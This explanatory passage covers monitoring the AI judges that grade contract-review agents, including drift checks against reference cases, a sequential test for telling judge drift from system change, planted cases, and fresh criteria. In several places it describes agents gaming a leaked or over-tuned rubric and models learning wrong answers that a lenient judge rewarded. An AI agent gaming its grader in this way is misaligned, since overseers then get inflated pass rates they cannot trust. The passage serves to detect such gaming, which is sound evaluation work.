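| The rubric or grades reach the agents' training data | Pass rate rises, but experts' acceptance rate doesn't | Fresh criteria, and experts' verdicts on new work |
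| Staff tune the agents to the rubric | The same, often with stock phrases in the recommendations | Fresh criteria, and no bonuses tied to the pass rate |

The grader can change even if the company does nothing. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, measured how far habits that an agent learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on one kind of task carried over to another. The carryover was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 but zero in all eight runs in June, under the same model name and with the same procedure.

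Liu blames a silent update, but the effect came back in late June when the requests went through another provider, so the first intermediary may have caused the change rather than GPT-4o itself. In either case, someone relying on the May result would have been wrong a few weeks later. Liu recommends recording the version date and measuring the evaluator again every month, and the provider should be recorded too.

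Leaks into training data are harder to detect, because another grading model may miss them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports on models trained with judges' verdicts as rewards. With the default pass mark, the models learned 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because the judge had rewarded them. A stricter pass mark reduced this to about one, but the models then withheld 20 to 44 correct answers they could have given per 100 new questions.

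The judges also shared many of their errors. When one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the others also rejected it in 61 to 88 per cent of cases. So if grades leak, the company can't rely on a second model to reveal what the agents have learned from the first.

### A drift check with 200 reference cases

The calibration set can also serve as fixed reference cases. Its recommendations and the experts' verdicts never change, so the company can have the grader reassess all 200 recommendations every month and compare the results. Suppose the April check gives these figures.

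| | Original test | April check |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable recommendations passed | 126 of 140 (90%) | 133 of 140 (95%) |
| Unacceptable recommendations failed | 48 of 60 (80%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Pass rate on 1,000 new recommendations | 69% | 77% |

Some verdicts always change from one run to the next, so the company has to look at the direction of the changes. Here, 24 verdicts changed, 20 from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail. If the grader were as strict as before, both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 1 in 650 checks.

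That threshold matters because the company repeats the check every month. If each check independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent. To keep the yearly risk at or below 5 per cent, the company can require a result that would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 240 checks. The April result meets this standard.

The grader has become more lenient, and this changes what the 77 per cent pass rate means. With the old error rates, the corrected share of acceptable recommendations would be

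(0.77 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 81%

With the April rates, it is

(0.77 + 0.65 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.65 − 1) = 70%

The agents' work is about as good as before, give or take 9 points, and the apparent improvement comes from the grader. A pass is also less reliable, because 14 per cent of passes are now wrong, up from 9 per cent.

The company should replace the error rates in the report and treat every grade since the last clean check as provisional. An expert or a recalibrated grader should review the unsigned contracts that passed in that time. If the provider still offers the old version of the model, switching back is quicker, but the company has to rerun the reference cases to confirm that it worked.

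### Telling a drifting grader from a changing system

A monthly check suits a company with a few hundred contracts. For a product that gives thousands of answers a day, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) runs the comparison continuously. A judge model scores a sample of the new answers, and after every fifth answer it rescores one of 200 old answers that people have already scored. A change in the product can't affect the old answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

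Li's method avoids the problem of repeated checks by keeping a running total that starts at 1. Each rescored answer multiplies the total by

factor = 1 + stake × (usual gap − current gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, on a rescaled range, and the method sets the stake from earlier results. This total grows when the judge becomes harsher, and a second total with the opposite sign grows when the judge becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the average factor is 1, and the chance that any given total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. Five qualities and two directions make ten totals, so the risk of a false alarm about the judge is at most 10 per cent, however often anyone checks the totals.

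A similar test monitors the scores of new answers. If only that test raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system has changed. If the test on the reference answers also raises an alarm, earlier or within a set number of answers afterwards, the verdict is that the judge has changed. Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers from two collections and counted how often the verdict was right.

| What changed | Reference answers | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
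|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200, one after every 5 | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Judge model replaced by a slightly more lenient one | 200, one after every 5 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Same replacement | 50, one after every 20 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Judge told to be stricter | 200, one after every 5 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| System got worse | 200, one after every 5 | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The common practice of running a standard significance test after every new score did far worse. On the chatbot answers, it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams where nothing had changed.

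With the small reference set, the method nearly always failed to detect the more lenient judge. When a larger shift towards harshness was introduced artificially, the drop in scores on new answers could trigger the system alarm before a small set revealed the judge's change. In 48 of 60 such runs on chatbot answers, the method wrongly attributed that change to the product. A company that keeps only a handful of reference cases may therefore repair agents that were working well.

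Even with 200 reference answers, detecting the more lenient judge typically took about 500 new chatbot answers. A contract company would wait months for that many, so regrading the whole set at once makes more sense. The method also can't separate two simultaneous changes. In half of the runs with the stricter judge, the system had also got worse, but the correct verdict under Li's rule was still "judge". After such an alarm, the company has to recalibrate the grader before it can say anything about the agents.

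### Planted cases and fresh criteria

Reference cases usually come from saved files, so they can miss a fault in how live contracts reach the grader. For example, if new scanning software starts dropping annexes, the grader will still do well on the saved files. The company can detect this by planting cases with a known verdict among the live ones. An expert takes a scanned contract with a forbidden liability term in an annex, pairs it with a recommendation that fails to account for the term, and submits both through the normal route.

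If the grader caught 80 per cent of such planted faults when the company first tested it, it should catch about 16 of 20 new ones. At that rate, it would catch 11 or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. Planted cases also work with human graders, whose attention may slip after a long run of good recommendations. The company must exclude planted cases from the pass rate, and nobody should be able to mistake one for a contract awaiting signature.

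Another kind of planted case checks whether the private rubric has leaked to the agents, just as an impossible answer exposed copying in one of Wahi's test suites. The contract company could put an invented term, such as "reciprocal pallet indemnity", into a note in the rubric. If the agents warn the manager about reciprocal pallet indemnity, they have seen the rubric.

Fresh criteria can reveal tuning by staff, which leaves no such trace. Wahi's system raises a warning when the pass rate rises on the cases used for improvement but not on those held back. The company can apply the same idea to criteria by having experts write new ones every few months, based on the same purchasing rules, and keep them from the AI department until the grading is finished.

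A lower score on the new criteria may only mean that they are harder. The company should therefore run an earlier version of the agents on the same contracts and grade both versions on both sets of criteria. If the new version scores 15 percentage points higher than the earlier one on the old criteria but only 2 points higher on the new criteria, most of the apparent improvement is probably specific to the old rubric.

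Reference cases also become less useful over time. The purchasing rules may change, or someone may use the cases to adjust the grader's instructions, after which good results on them prove little. Li also notes that the human labels need updating when people's standards change. The company can replace a quarter of the set each year with recent recommendations that experts have assessed, and grade the old and new sets side by side once, so that it doesn't mistake a change of cases for a change in the grader.
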